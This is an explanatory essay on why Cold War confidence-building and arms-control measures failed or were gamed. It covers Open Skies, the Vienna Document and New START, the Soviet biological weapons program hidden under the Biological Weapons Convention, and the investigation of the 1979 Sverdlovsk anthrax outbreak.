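# Why some Cold War confidence-building measures failed or were gamed

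## What these measures were and how they were supposed to work

A confidence-building measure is a step a state takes to show a rival that it is not preparing an attack or breaking a rule. It might hand over a list of its army units, announce a large exercise weeks ahead, let foreign officers walk around a base, or let a foreign aircraft photograph its territory. From the early 1970s to the early 1990s, the United States, the Soviet Union and most countries of Europe agreed on many such steps, alongside treaties that banned or limited particular weapons. Several of these agreements outlived the Soviet Union by decades, but few of them work today as their negotiators intended.

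### The fear of a surprise attack

NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact faced each other across the middle of Europe, and each feared a surprise attack. Secrecy increased this fear because it hid harmless military activities along with threatening ones. Troops leaving barracks for an exercise look much like troops leaving for an invasion, at least for the first few days.

The best-known scare came in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed its procedures for nuclear war in the exercise Able Archer. According to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a forum of 57 states that includes Russia and the United States, the Soviet side read the exercise as possible cover for a pre-emptive strike, raised alert levels and mobilized units. Luck and back-channel diplomacy ended the episode. Sokov (2025), in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*,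 writes only that Moscow "apparently" took the exercise for preparation for an attack. Historians still argue about how close the danger was, but even in the mildest version, NATO had no good way to prove that it was not planning an attack.

The idea of addressing this through openness predates all of the agreements. In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other from the air, to guard against "the possibility of a great surprise attack", a phrase that appears in the OSCE's *20 years of Open Skies*. Moscow refused. Reassurance was only part of the purpose. *Open Skies*, an explainer by Masters for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the proposal as the public half of an effort to get warning of an attack, with the U-2 spy plane as the secret half. When President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, he expected it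 to favor his side. He later wrote that the United States was already so open that the Soviets would learn little from flying over it, whereas "We had much to learn about the Soviet Union." Both governments knew that a secretive state gives up more through equal openness than an open one does.

### Reassurance and verification

Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement, so it needs a rule to test. In the INF Treaty of 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles, and inspectors could check that the missiles were gone. Confidence-building works through openness, so it can work even where the parties have banned nothing. No rule forbids a neighbor's military exercise, but officers who watch it can report, if all goes well, that it really was an exercise.

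Verified limits are also usually set in treaties that parliaments have ratified, while confidence-building measures may be only politically binding. A government that breaks a politically binding commitment faces diplomatic consequences but violates no treaty. The Vienna Document, the main European agreement on exchanging military information, is only politically binding (German Federal Foreign Office, *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, 2025).

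The line between the two is blurry in practice. States that follow the Vienna Document accept inspections to confirm the figures they have handed over, which is a form of verification. The Open Skies Treaty, which put Eisenhower's idea into effect, is legally binding but limits no weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention is a binding ban on an entire category of weapon, but its negotiators gave it no verification system. Its members later added yearly reports on their biological activities. *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures* (2024) treats these reports as a weak substitute for verification, because participation is low and there are doubts about how complete and accurate the reports are. People commonly call all these arrangements confidence-building measures, and the Cold War failures include both kinds.

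These measures do not require the parties to like or believe each other. Sokov argues that the absence of trust is the reason to conclude verifiable treaties.

### The tools

The least demanding tool is the declaration, in which a party tells the others about its own facilities, forces or activities. Under the Vienna Document, each state sends the others yearly figures on its forces, along with its defense plans and budgets. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are due to report by 15 April each year on their research laboratories, biological defense programs, disease outbreaks, past weapons work and vaccine plants. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), which collects these reports, counted a record 113 for 2024. The convention had 189 members by then, so about two in five sent nothing even in the best year. Unless others can check a declaration, its accuracy depends on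 the honesty of the party that made it.

Notification means that a state tells the others in advance about an exercise or troop movement above a threshold, which is the size, range or quantity at which a rule starts to apply. Much of its value is that once governments routinely announce large exercises, a large unannounced movement is a warning. Vienna Document states can also ask one another to explain unusual military activity.

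The Open Skies Treaty allows its members to fly over one another's territory to observe it. According to the OSCE's *Open Skies*, the observing state gives 72 hours' notice, and the host must acknowledge it within 24 hours. The observers choose the route and may cross any part of the host's territory except a ten-kilometer strip along the border of a country outside the treaty. The aircraft is unarmed and carries only cameras and other sensors of types the parties have approved. The whole mission can last at most 96 hours. Observer and host both receive the photographs, and any other member can buy copies. Each state has a quota of flights it may make and another of flights it must accept, and the members renegotiate these quotas every autumn. Members had flown 836 missions by the end of 2011.

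An on-site inspection is a visit by another party's inspectors to a place the agreement covers, where they can see things an aerial camera cannot. Many inspections are routine checks of whether a declaration matches what is at the site. A challenge inspection is one that a party demands at short notice because it suspects something specific. Hosts worry about what else the visitors might learn, so some agreements provide for managed access, which are rules that let the host shield secrets unrelated to the agreement, for instance by covering equipment. The problem is worst at dual-use sites, which can serve both permitted and forbidden purposes, as when the same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a biological weapon.

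Inspection does not require friendly relations. After the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina, the former enemies accepted limits on tanks, artillery and aircraft in 1996 and began inspecting one another's bases. By the OSCE's count, they have since carried out more than 830 inspections and destroyed more than 10,000 weapons.

National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and listening stations, which it uses to monitor other states without their permission or help. Treaties that rely on them usually include a promise not to interfere with them. These systems are good at finding large outdoor objects, such as missile silos or radar stations, but much worse at detecting what happens inside buildings. They are also expensive, which is one reason smaller countries valued Open Skies.

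The parties then need somewhere to discuss the evidence, and most of the treaties have a standing consultative committee where they raise and argue over compliance questions. The Open Skies commission meets monthly in Vienna and, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*, decides by consensus, so an accused member can in effect veto a decision. Such a committee accomplishes nothing if governments don't use it. Sokov counts Washington and Moscow's failure to use the INF Treaty's commission among the reasons the treaty collapsed, though he does not claim that using it would have saved the treaty.

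These measures depended on reciprocity. Each side got the same access it gave and could withdraw whatever the other withdrew. This gave both sides a reason to cooperate, but it also meant that one side's refusal could quickly lead the other to refuse too.

### The agreements

Seven agreements matter most for the history of these failures. The ABM and INF treaties were between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the other five have many members.

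| Agreement | What the parties promised | How others could check | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (signed 1972, in force 1975) | Never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, and to destroy any they had | No inspections; consultation, complaints to the UN Security Council, yearly declarations since 1987 | In force, with 189 members as of September 2025; still no verification system |
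| ABM Treaty (1972) | Not to build a nationwide defense against long-range ballistic missiles | National technical means; a consultative body | Ended in 2002, after US withdrawal |
| Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Among much else, to give notice of large military maneuvers | No inspections; observers only by the host's invitation | Still a political commitment, though later documents have overtaken its military provisions |
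| Stockholm Document (1986) | To give notice of exercises above a threshold and invite observers | On-site inspections that the host could not refuse | Superseded by the Vienna Document |
| INF Treaty (1987) | To eliminate all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspections until 2001; national technical means; a consultative body | Ended in 2019, after US withdrawal |
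| Vienna Document (1990, latest version 2011) | To exchange yearly military data, give notice of exercises and invite observers | Inspections and evaluation visits | Still applies to 57 states; Russia stopped carrying it out in 2022 |
| Open Skies Treaty (signed 1992, in force 2002) | To accept unarmed observation flights over the whole national territory | The flights themselves; a consultative body | In force among 32 states; the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |

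The biological convention is the one where members are still discussing verification, which is on a working group's agenda. But after its August 2026 session, the group had five negotiating days left to finish a report for the 2027 review conference, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit.

In the table, the INF Treaty, the Vienna Document and Open Skies all date from 1987 to 1992, when the Soviet Union was opening up and then falling apart. They lasted a long time and then broke down within about three years of one another. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. It sorted them into four levels of oversight: none, consultation, self-reporting that nobody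 checks, and independent verification. Nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The sorting may be rough because the work came out of a two-day research event, but the drop from 17 to zero is large enough that reclassifying a fair number of agreements would not erase it.

Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs mutual trust at a moment when both sides feel highly vulnerable, whereas Sokov sees distrust as the reason for verification. The ABM Treaty, which the two superpowers negotiated during the Vietnam War, fits Sokov's view better, but it relied on national technical means. The Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors on its soil only under Mikhail Gorbachev, and on that harder kind of verification Wan and colleagues seem closer to the truth.

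### Three kinds of failure

In a secret violation, a party breaks a rule while claiming to follow it, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention. A treaty violated this way can appear to outsiders to be working, because the cheating government still attends meetings and signs statements.

Hollowing out is slower and easier to see, but often no single act is a clear breach. A government keeps the form of a measure while removing its content. It can divide an exercise so that each part falls under the threshold, put as little as possible in a declaration, or take visitors on a tour that avoids the buildings they came to see. Sometimes a government does this openly. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) reported that in March 2023 Russia confirmed it was no longer supplying its yearly data under the Vienna Document, and reportedly added that it was not renouncing its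 obligation.

Abandonment happens in public, when a party withdraws or lets an agreement expire, and it is often legal. Even the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no end date, allows a member to leave on three months' notice if it explains which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, according to NTI. Leaving does not prove that the measure was badly designed, because governments also leave agreements that work when relations sour or a new leadership dislikes the terms.

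An agreement can move from one of these conditions to another, as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, did in its final six years. It entered into force in 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It had nearly every tool described above. NTI's *The End of New START* lists short-notice inspections of nuclear bases, regular data exchanges and notifications, protection for national technical means, and a commission that had to meet at least twice a year. The two governments agreed to pause inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia refused to restart them in 2022, and in February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia said it would respect the numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data and barring Russian inspectors.

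The caps therefore stayed in place for three more years with almost no way to verify compliance. American officials reported no sign of a large Russian breakout, but they also reported, three years in a row, that without inspections they could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit. Satellite images can be used to count silos, but they don't show how many warheads are inside a missile's nose cone.

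New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin had offered to observe its central limits for another year, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) points out that the offer did not include verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang 2026) reported that Washington had not formally answered by the deadline, and that Russia's foreign minister then said Russia would keep to the limits only as long as the United States did. By June the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) was writing that the strategic nuclear arms control framework "has collapsed".

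The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. No negotiations on a successor treaty had begun by December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). For now the United States and Russia have no treaty right to inspect each other's nuclear forces, so each must rely mainly on its own satellites and other intelligence.

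## A ban without inspection: the Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and then built the largest germ weapons program any country has ever run. It could do this partly because the Convention did not provide for inspections.

### What members promised

Article I forbids germs and toxins in types or quantities that members cannot justify for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", along with any weapon or delivery equipment designed to spread them in war. Under Article II, members may convert existing stocks to peaceful use instead of destroying them.

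Negotiators could hardly have left out the exemption for peaceful work. A country has to grow plague to make a plague vaccine, and it has to know how anthrax spores behave in air to protect its soldiers from them. Article I therefore bans no germ outright. Whether a laboratory is violating it depends on how much it grows and why. The reason depends on people's intentions, so from the outside a weapons program can look a lot like a well-funded public health program.

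According to Leitenberg's *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (1996), the Convention's lack of inspectors reflected Moscow's refusal to consider them before 1986. Washington had less reason than usual to insist on them, because President Richard Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in November 1969 and the United States was destroying its stocks regardless of what Moscow did.

The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections, which left members to consult one another under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. As a permanent member of the Council, the Soviet Union could veto any resolution against itself.

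No state used Article VI until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running military biological work in Ukraine. Russia first called a consultative meeting under Article V, which ended without a consensus, although The Trench's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* reports that a large majority of participating states rejected the charge. The Security Council resolution that followed got two votes in favor, three against and ten abstentions, according to the Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*. The United States, Britain and France, which all hold vetoes, cast the votes against. A permanent member could also veto a well-founded complaint against itself.

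### The decision to expand

Outside historians have not seen the documents behind the Soviet decision. Much of what they know comes from Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who published a 900-page history of the program in 2012. The two men interviewed about a dozen of its former scientists, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the book from the Federation of American Scientists. Zilinskas returned to the decision in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016). The scientists who talked had worked on the civilian side and were not cleared to know what the generals or the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed. His account of the motives is therefore a reconstruction, as he acknowledges.

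The Soviet Union already had germ weapons when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The Red Army had begun work on them in 1928, and Zilinskas lists nine agents from this first program, including anthrax, plague and smallpox. But by the late 1960s the program was in poor shape. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko, backed by Stalin and then Khrushchev, had kept modern genetics out of Soviet biology for three decades, and most Soviet microbiologists did not understand the molecular work being done in Western laboratories. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made germ weapons pointless. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the program, later claimed that the high command had considered closing it.

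Zilinskas credits two men with reversing this. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted chemist and loyal party member who became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties, and soon afterwards a scientific adviser to the Politburo. He saw that Soviet biology was falling behind and seems to have decided that only military money would close the gap quickly. Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who later defected, heard from friends in the Academy that Ovchinnikov had sent the party's Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971, though Pasechnik never read it himself. It was reportedly modeled on a physicist's appeal to Stalin for an atomic bomb and asked for a long-term state program to make weapons with the new biotechnology. Colleagues also remembered Ovchinnikov complaining that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs: "But offer one weapon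 and you'll get full support." Zilinskas allows that the line may be apocryphal.

Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor and general, had run the General Staff's germ warfare directorate since the 1950s. He needed an answer to the officers who doubted him, and Ovchinnikov gave him one by arguing that the Americans were likely to use genetic engineering to make new pathogens, so it would be dangerous for the Soviet Union to stop. The Politburo under Leonid Brezhnev left most weapons decisions to the Defense Ministry, so nobody above the General Staff was likely to object if Smirnov could win it over.

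The exact dates are uncertain. Zilinskas puts the decision between 1969 and 1971, and describes a top-secret 1971 edict that prioritized military biotechnology and ordered the creation of a new organization, Biopreparat. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* dates its founding to a secret decree by Brezhnev in 1973. The current head of Ovchinnikov's old institute has also mentioned a first decree in 1973, with two more in 1981 and 1985. The accounts are consistent if the leadership decided in 1971 and needed two years to set up the organization. In that case, Soviet diplomats signed the ban after their government had decided to break it. Even if the expansion began only in 1973, it was under way before the Convention came into force in March 1975.

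Zilinskas lists the good chance of keeping the program secret among Moscow's reasons for going ahead with it. Because the ban came without inspections, Moscow could sign at little risk and appear to comply. But weapons kept secret could not deter other countries. Signing also led Moscow to hide the work more closely. According to Zilinskas, the germ program was classified even more highly than the nuclear one because germ weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, were about to become illegal.

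### Biopreparat

The Soviet military had hidden germ work inside civilian ministries before, and Biopreparat did so on a far larger scale. It was officially a civilian association under the ministry for the medical and microbiological industries, but it reported to the Defense Ministry's 15th Directorate. That directorate replaced Smirnov's old one in the early 1970s, and Smirnov headed it until he retired in 1985.

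NTI describes the Defense Ministry as Biopreparat's sole customer and a key source of its staff. "Sole customer" can only apply to the weapons work, because Biopreparat also did genuine pharmaceutical and biotechnological research. By 1990 it had about 38 facilities, and some had nothing to do with weapons. This civilian work made the cover story credible. The Soviet Union had a large civilian industry that grew microbes to make drugs, dietary supplements and protein, so another fermentation plant did not look odd. Zilinskas calls this kind of cover, a legitimate industrial reason for a place to exist, a "legend". Ken Alibek (formerly Kanatjan Alibekov), who had been Biopreparat's first deputy director, said the civilian identity let its researchers do genetic engineering and deal with Western colleagues without arousing much suspicion.

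People in the program knew only their own part of it. Work on weapons against humans was codenamed Ferment. The Ministry of Agriculture ran Ekology, the work on weapons against livestock and crops. Institutes of the Health Ministry and the Academy of Sciences did other parts of the work. According to NTI, this division hid the program's full scale even from senior Politburo officials. Everyone from the secret laboratories whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended KGB briefings, where officers told them that the United States was still developing germ weapons and the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found the briefings crude but kept working.

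Biopreparat kept much of its production capacity idle. Jonathan Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999) lists six standby plants, five in Russia and one at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, that were to start large-scale production in wartime. By 1987 the complex could make 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week if Moscow gave the order. Standby capacity suits germ weapons because many agents do not keep well. It is also easier to hide, since an empty fermenter contains no forbidden germ and its owner can call it spare capacity for antibiotics. NTI reports that some plants could also load munitions, which would have been harder to explain as civilian work.

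The new program was also more ambitious scientifically than the old one. Soviet scientists assessed about 50 agents, and Zilinskas lists 15 that they turned into weapons, four of them for use only against livestock. From 1984, the top priority for Biopreparat's institutes was to make bacteria, such as those that cause plague and tularemia, resistant to Western antibiotics. One project, Hunter, tried to combine a bacterium with a virus so that treating the bacterium with an antibiotic would release the virus. According to the Federation of American Scientists' review, every other national program used only traditional microbiology.

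### How large it was

The usual figures for the whole program are 65,000 or 70,000 people.

| Employer | NTI | Tucker (1999) |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | 30,000 to 40,000 | About 40,000 |
| Defense Ministry | About 15,000 | About 15,000 |
| Ministry of Agriculture | About 10,000 | About 10,000 |
| Academy of Sciences, Health Ministry and others | No figure | Hundreds in the Academy, plus an unstated number elsewhere |
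| Total | About 65,000 | About 70,000 |

The two columns agree well, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks. Tucker took his numbers from Alibek, and NTI probably did too, since its figures are so close, down to the same 9,000 scientists and engineers in Biopreparat. NTI's three rows add up to between 55,000 and 65,000, and its total uses the top of that range. Tucker's total is larger mainly because he allows for smaller employers.

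Alibek was well placed to know how many people Biopreparat employed, but less so to know the staff numbers at the military institutes. Outside experts have disputed some of his other claims, including his claim that the Soviets used tularemia against the German army at Stalingrad.

The larger problem is that the figures cover everyone on the payroll, including people in plants that made ordinary medicines, technicians who never learned what their work was for and, presumably, clerks. The number of people who knowingly made weapons must have been much smaller, but no published source gives it. NTI puts spending at 100 to 200 million rubles a year at the program's height, or roughly 1,500 to 3,000 rubles for each of 65,000 people. That was about an ordinary Soviet salary at the time, which would have left little for laboratories and test ranges. Either the real budget was larger, perhaps with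 some of it in other ministries' accounts, or many of the 65,000 spent most of their time on other work.

Counts of sites vary for similar reasons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Leitenberg's testimony to the US House of Representatives, gives 40 to 50 facilities across the Defense, Agriculture and Health ministries and Biopreparat, plus a large military test site. Tucker counts 47 outside the military and five inside it. NTI counts at least a dozen military installations. The total depends on whether one counts a branch laboratory or a storage depot as a separate facility.

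The size of the stockpile is more disputed. Alibek wrote of hundreds of tons in his memoir, *Biohazard*. NTI reports that the complex produced tens to hundreds of tons of anthrax, plague and smallpox every year to maintain its quotas. General Anatoly Kuntsevich, a former deputy head of the Soviet chemical forces who had more reason than most to play the matter down, told a Russian newspaper in 1992 that there had been no stockpile, because biological weapons "cannot be kept for a long time". They do deteriorate, but that is also a reason to produce them constantly, which is how NTI explains the quotas. The US government concluded in January 1993 that the program had included production, weapons and stockpiles.

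### Why Moscow did it

Ovchinnikov's desire for research money and Smirnov's defense of his directorate explain how the proposal reached the top leadership, but not why the General Staff wanted the weapons.

According to Zilinskas, Soviet planners around 1970 believed the United States was ahead in strategic weapons and would come out of an all-out nuclear war in better shape. Spreading smallpox or plague over a few American cities might start an epidemic among the survivors and offset that advantage. The Soviets also worried about China, whose troops they had fought on the border in 1969. Many of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named China as the target because of its large population. A war with China would have required a germ that does not spread easily, since an epidemic could cross into neighboring countries. Zilinskas suggests Marburg virus, which the program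 did turn into a weapon.

These uses are plausible, but they rest on the educated guesses of people without access to war plans. Some evidence also suggests that germ weapons were marginal to Soviet strategy. In the early 1990s a team of American researchers interviewed former Soviet planners at length, and neither of the two resulting volumes contains the word "biological". Zilinskas attributes this to secrecy, since very few people on the General Staff would have known of the program. But the omission would be just as likely if the planners who did know had little use for it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' review, Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not settle who the weapons were for, even after 900 pages.

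Habit and imitation also helped keep the program going. It had existed for four decades, with institutes, a test island and a general whose career depended on it. The Soviet military tended to copy whatever new technology it thought the Americans were acquiring. In 1970 "Ethnic Weapons", the lead article in a journal for senior officers published by the US Army's staff college, discussed engineered agents that would harm only some populations. In the Soviet Union an article like that would usually have signaled official approval, so Soviet readers probably assumed this one did too.

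A story also circulated in Moscow that Nixon had lied, and that Washington had closed its military laboratories but moved the work to universities and private companies. American and foreign journalists watched the United States destroy its germ weapons, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centers. He complained that the visit was superficial. The story was hard to disprove because it could account for anything a visitor might see.

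The United States had encouraged this suspicion in the late 1960s, when its agencies ran a secret deception operation that fed the Soviet Union false hints of a clandestine American germ weapons program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have reinforced a belief that already existed in Moscow. But Leitenberg testified in 2014 that, after interviews with former Politburo staff, foreign ministry officials and senior scientists, he had concluded that the operation did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the Convention.

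The two judgments are compatible, because a false hint can strengthen a belief without changing what anyone does. The timing supports the narrower one. A secret Soviet decree of August 1967 had already called for preparations in response to what it described as an extensive American chemical and biological program, which the United States did have at the time. By Zilinskas's dating, Petrovsky's tour came after Moscow had decided. Zilinskas also thinks the heads of the KGB and military intelligence must have known that the Americans had stopped, but that the officials choosing weapons may not have been told. Military intelligence had a record of exaggerating American strength to win money for projects it favored. So the belief that the American program continued was probably sincere among lower officials, and at higher levels it probably helped Smirnov's side by giving them an argument that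 few others in the room had the information to contest. Inspection rights in the United States would have given skeptics in Moscow a way to challenge that argument, although it is doubtful that anyone there wanted to.

### How the secret came out

Western intelligence agencies suspected a Soviet program for decades but could prove very little. A 1963 American estimate judged that the Soviet Union had an active research effort but identified no factory for mass production and no stockpile. Leitenberg and Zilinskas rate the intelligence of the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value" and that of the 1980s as only somewhat better. A 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk increased suspicion, and in annual compliance reports from 1984 the US government accused the Soviet Union of violating the Convention. At the Convention's 1986 review conference, the Soviet representative denied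 that the country possessed biological weapons or did research to produce them.

The proof came from people who had worked in the program. In 1989 Pasechnik, who worked at a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain. He described a network of nominally civilian laboratories, and the British and Americans realized that they had badly underestimated the program. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher pressed Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who denied that a program existed. How much Gorbachev knew or controlled is unclear. NTI reports that he tried to shut the program down, but that the military and party leaders who oversaw it obstructed him.

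Alibekov defected to the United States in 1992. He had seen far more than Pasechnik, and much of what outsiders now know comes from his long debriefing. He also warned that newly independent Russia was continuing parts of the program. Another defector followed in the autumn of 1993, according to Leitenberg. For more than a decade after the Convention took effect, an organization with tens of thousands of employees had hidden its purpose well enough that foreign governments could only suspect it. One well-placed witness did more to expose it than all the satellite photographs, in which a Biopreparat plant looked like a pharmaceutical factory.

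Even with a witness, the US and British governments took three years to get an admission. They had leverage by then, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and Russia needed help. The US Congress barred money for dismantling Russian strategic weapons unless the president could certify that Russia was committed to moving toward compliance with its arms control agreements.

### Admission and denial

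In January 1992, just before a visit to the United States, President Boris Yeltsin spoke of "a lag in implementing" the Convention. On 11 April he issued a decree banning biological programs that violated it. Kuntsevich, whom Yeltsin had put in charge of the committee that was to carry out the decree, was more direct in his newspaper interview that September, acknowledging "clear violations" and saying that remnants of the offensive program had survived until 1991. Leitenberg, writing in 1996, knew of no other case in which a superpower had admitted to total violation of an arms control treaty concluded since the Second World War.

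Yeltsin apparently lacked the power to enforce his decree. In April 1994 American officials said that his orders had "not filtered down to the working levels". According to NTI, many of the officers who had run the Soviet program went on to control Russia's biological defense program and the commission meant to oversee disarmament. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to laboratory visits, but these broke down before any reached the military institutes.

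After Vladimir Putin became acting president at the end of 1999, the Russian government took back the admission. It has since maintained that the Soviet Union did only defensive research, which the Convention permits. It has also made revealing information about the old program a crime.

American accusations have continued, but their wording has changed. Arms Control Today (2005) quoted that year's compliance report as charging that Russia "continues to maintain an offensive" program. Yet *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article in Georgetown University's international affairs journal, describes the 2021 report as the first to make such a finding explicitly. The 2005 wording also looks explicit, so the 2021 report probably returned to the earlier charge after some years of more cautious language. According to the same article, the United States did not formally raise the matter under the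 Convention in 2021.

The State Department (2025) assessed in April that Russia maintains an offensive program in violation of Articles I and II, having absorbed the Soviet program instead of dismantling it. The public evidence does not fully support this conclusion. The department cites Russia's silence about its military sites, its failure to show that key activities had ended, and expensive renovations at a Defense Ministry institute in Sergiyev Posad that once worked on turning viruses into weapons. A secretive defensive program could look much the same from outside. The department may well have better evidence that it cannot publish, but readers cannot evaluate it.

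Zilinskas was more cautious in 2016. He thought Russia had what it needed for a new offensive program and feared that Putin's government might start one. But when an interviewer, Gudbergsdottir, asked what had become of the Soviet program in Putin's Russia, he answered, "Truthfully, we don't know." The military institutes were still closed to outsiders. According to the State Department, the United States and Russia held no discussions on the subject in 2024.

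## Accusations nobody could settle: Sverdlovsk and yellow rain

An accident nearly exposed the Soviet program ten years before the first defector described it. In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 kilometers east of Moscow. The US government blamed a military germ laboratory and was right, but 13 years passed before independent scientists could investigate in the city. In the meantime the US also accused the Soviet Union of supplying poison to its allies in Southeast Asia, but other laboratories checked the evidence and found that it did not support the charge. Many scientists doubted both accusations, and for years no neutral investigator could reach the sites.

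### A rumor from a closed city

The first report of the Sverdlovsk outbreak appeared in October 1979 in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with ties to Soviet émigrés. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts then reviewed satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. The analysts found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and learned that the Soviet defense minister had visited.

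At first the CIA thought this was too little evidence to support a conclusion. By March 1980 American intelligence agencies had become more confident, and the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* assigned a "high probability" to an active weapons program at the site. The State Department dissented in part, agreeing that the accident had involved weapons stocks but seeing too little evidence of current production.

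The American ambassador raised the matter in Moscow on 17 March 1980, four days before the Biological Weapons Convention's first review conference was due to end in Geneva. Article V obliged members to consult one another about problems but set no procedure or deadline. Members first agreed at that conference that any of them could ask for a meeting of experts.

Moscow replied on 20 March, and the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980) contains a translation. Moscow confirmed an outbreak of anthrax, blamed meat from cattle sold without veterinary checks, and declared that the episode had "no relationship" to the Convention. The official who delivered the reply also complained that everything the ambassador had said on 17 March was in the press a day later. By then a State Department spokesman had spoken publicly of "disturbing indications" of a violation,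 according to Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* The publicity let Soviet officials talk about American motives instead of anthrax. Some people thought it had also ruined any chance of settling the matter quietly, but that seems doubtful given what Moscow had to hide.

A week later Washington proposed confidential talks between the two countries' medical, public health and veterinary specialists. Soviet officials refused for years to discuss the outbreak in any detail, arguing that it was an internal public health matter outside the duty to consult. The United States never called a formal meeting under Article V or took a complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

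### An explanation that persuaded

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime campaigner against germ weapons, had examined the evidence for the US government in 1980 and was not convinced. In 1986, with Mikhail Gorbachev in power, he got an invitation to Moscow to meet four of the doctors who had dealt with the outbreak. In April 1988 two of them and a third colleague toured the United States, speaking to more than 200 doctors, scientists and arms control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge.

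They told a detailed story, which Meselson (1988) set out in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. In their account, a processing plant had failed to sterilize a 29-ton batch of bone meal properly. Farmers fed it to their animals, the animals caught anthrax, and private sellers put the meat on the market. Of the 96 people who fell ill, 79 had the intestinal form of the disease, and 64 of those died. The other 17 had skin infections and recovered. The doctors showed color photographs of damaged intestines from the autopsies. They also offered explanations for the outbreak's odd features. Almost no children fell ill, they said, because families saved meat for the adult doing the heaviest work and schools served only inspected meat. Nearly a third of the intestinal cases worked at one ceramics factory because meat from an infected carcass had been sold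 there.

Meselson called the account "plausible and consistent with what is known" about anthrax, and wanted Washington to review its version. The Federation of American Scientists, which published the article, described the evidence for both American charges as "largely discredited". Meselson told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. The CIA disagreed, and had subtitled its May 1988 analysis "The Deception Continues".

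The skeptics were wrong, but they had reasons for doubt. The American version then in circulation included an explosion, military doctors taking over from civilians and perhaps a thousand deaths, and none of these details held up. Even American analysts blamed tainted meat for the later deaths, because they believed that people who inhale anthrax spores fall ill within days, and people in Sverdlovsk had kept dying for nearly two months. Most of the American evidence was secret, so outsiders had to weigh intelligence they could not see against photographs from the accused government, which decided what its doctors could show. Meselson could check whether the Soviet account was consistent but had no way to verify it.

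### Mapping the victims

From 1990, as the Soviet Union fell apart, Russian newspapers printed interviews with local doctors who doubted the meat story. In May 1992 one paper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". Yeltsin gave no details. Meselson's team finally reached the city that June and went back in August 1993.

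The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues had to reconstruct them for *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). They started from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government used to compensate families, and compared it with gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and nine survivors or their relatives, about where each patient had been in early April 1979. They identified 77 cases, including 66 deaths.

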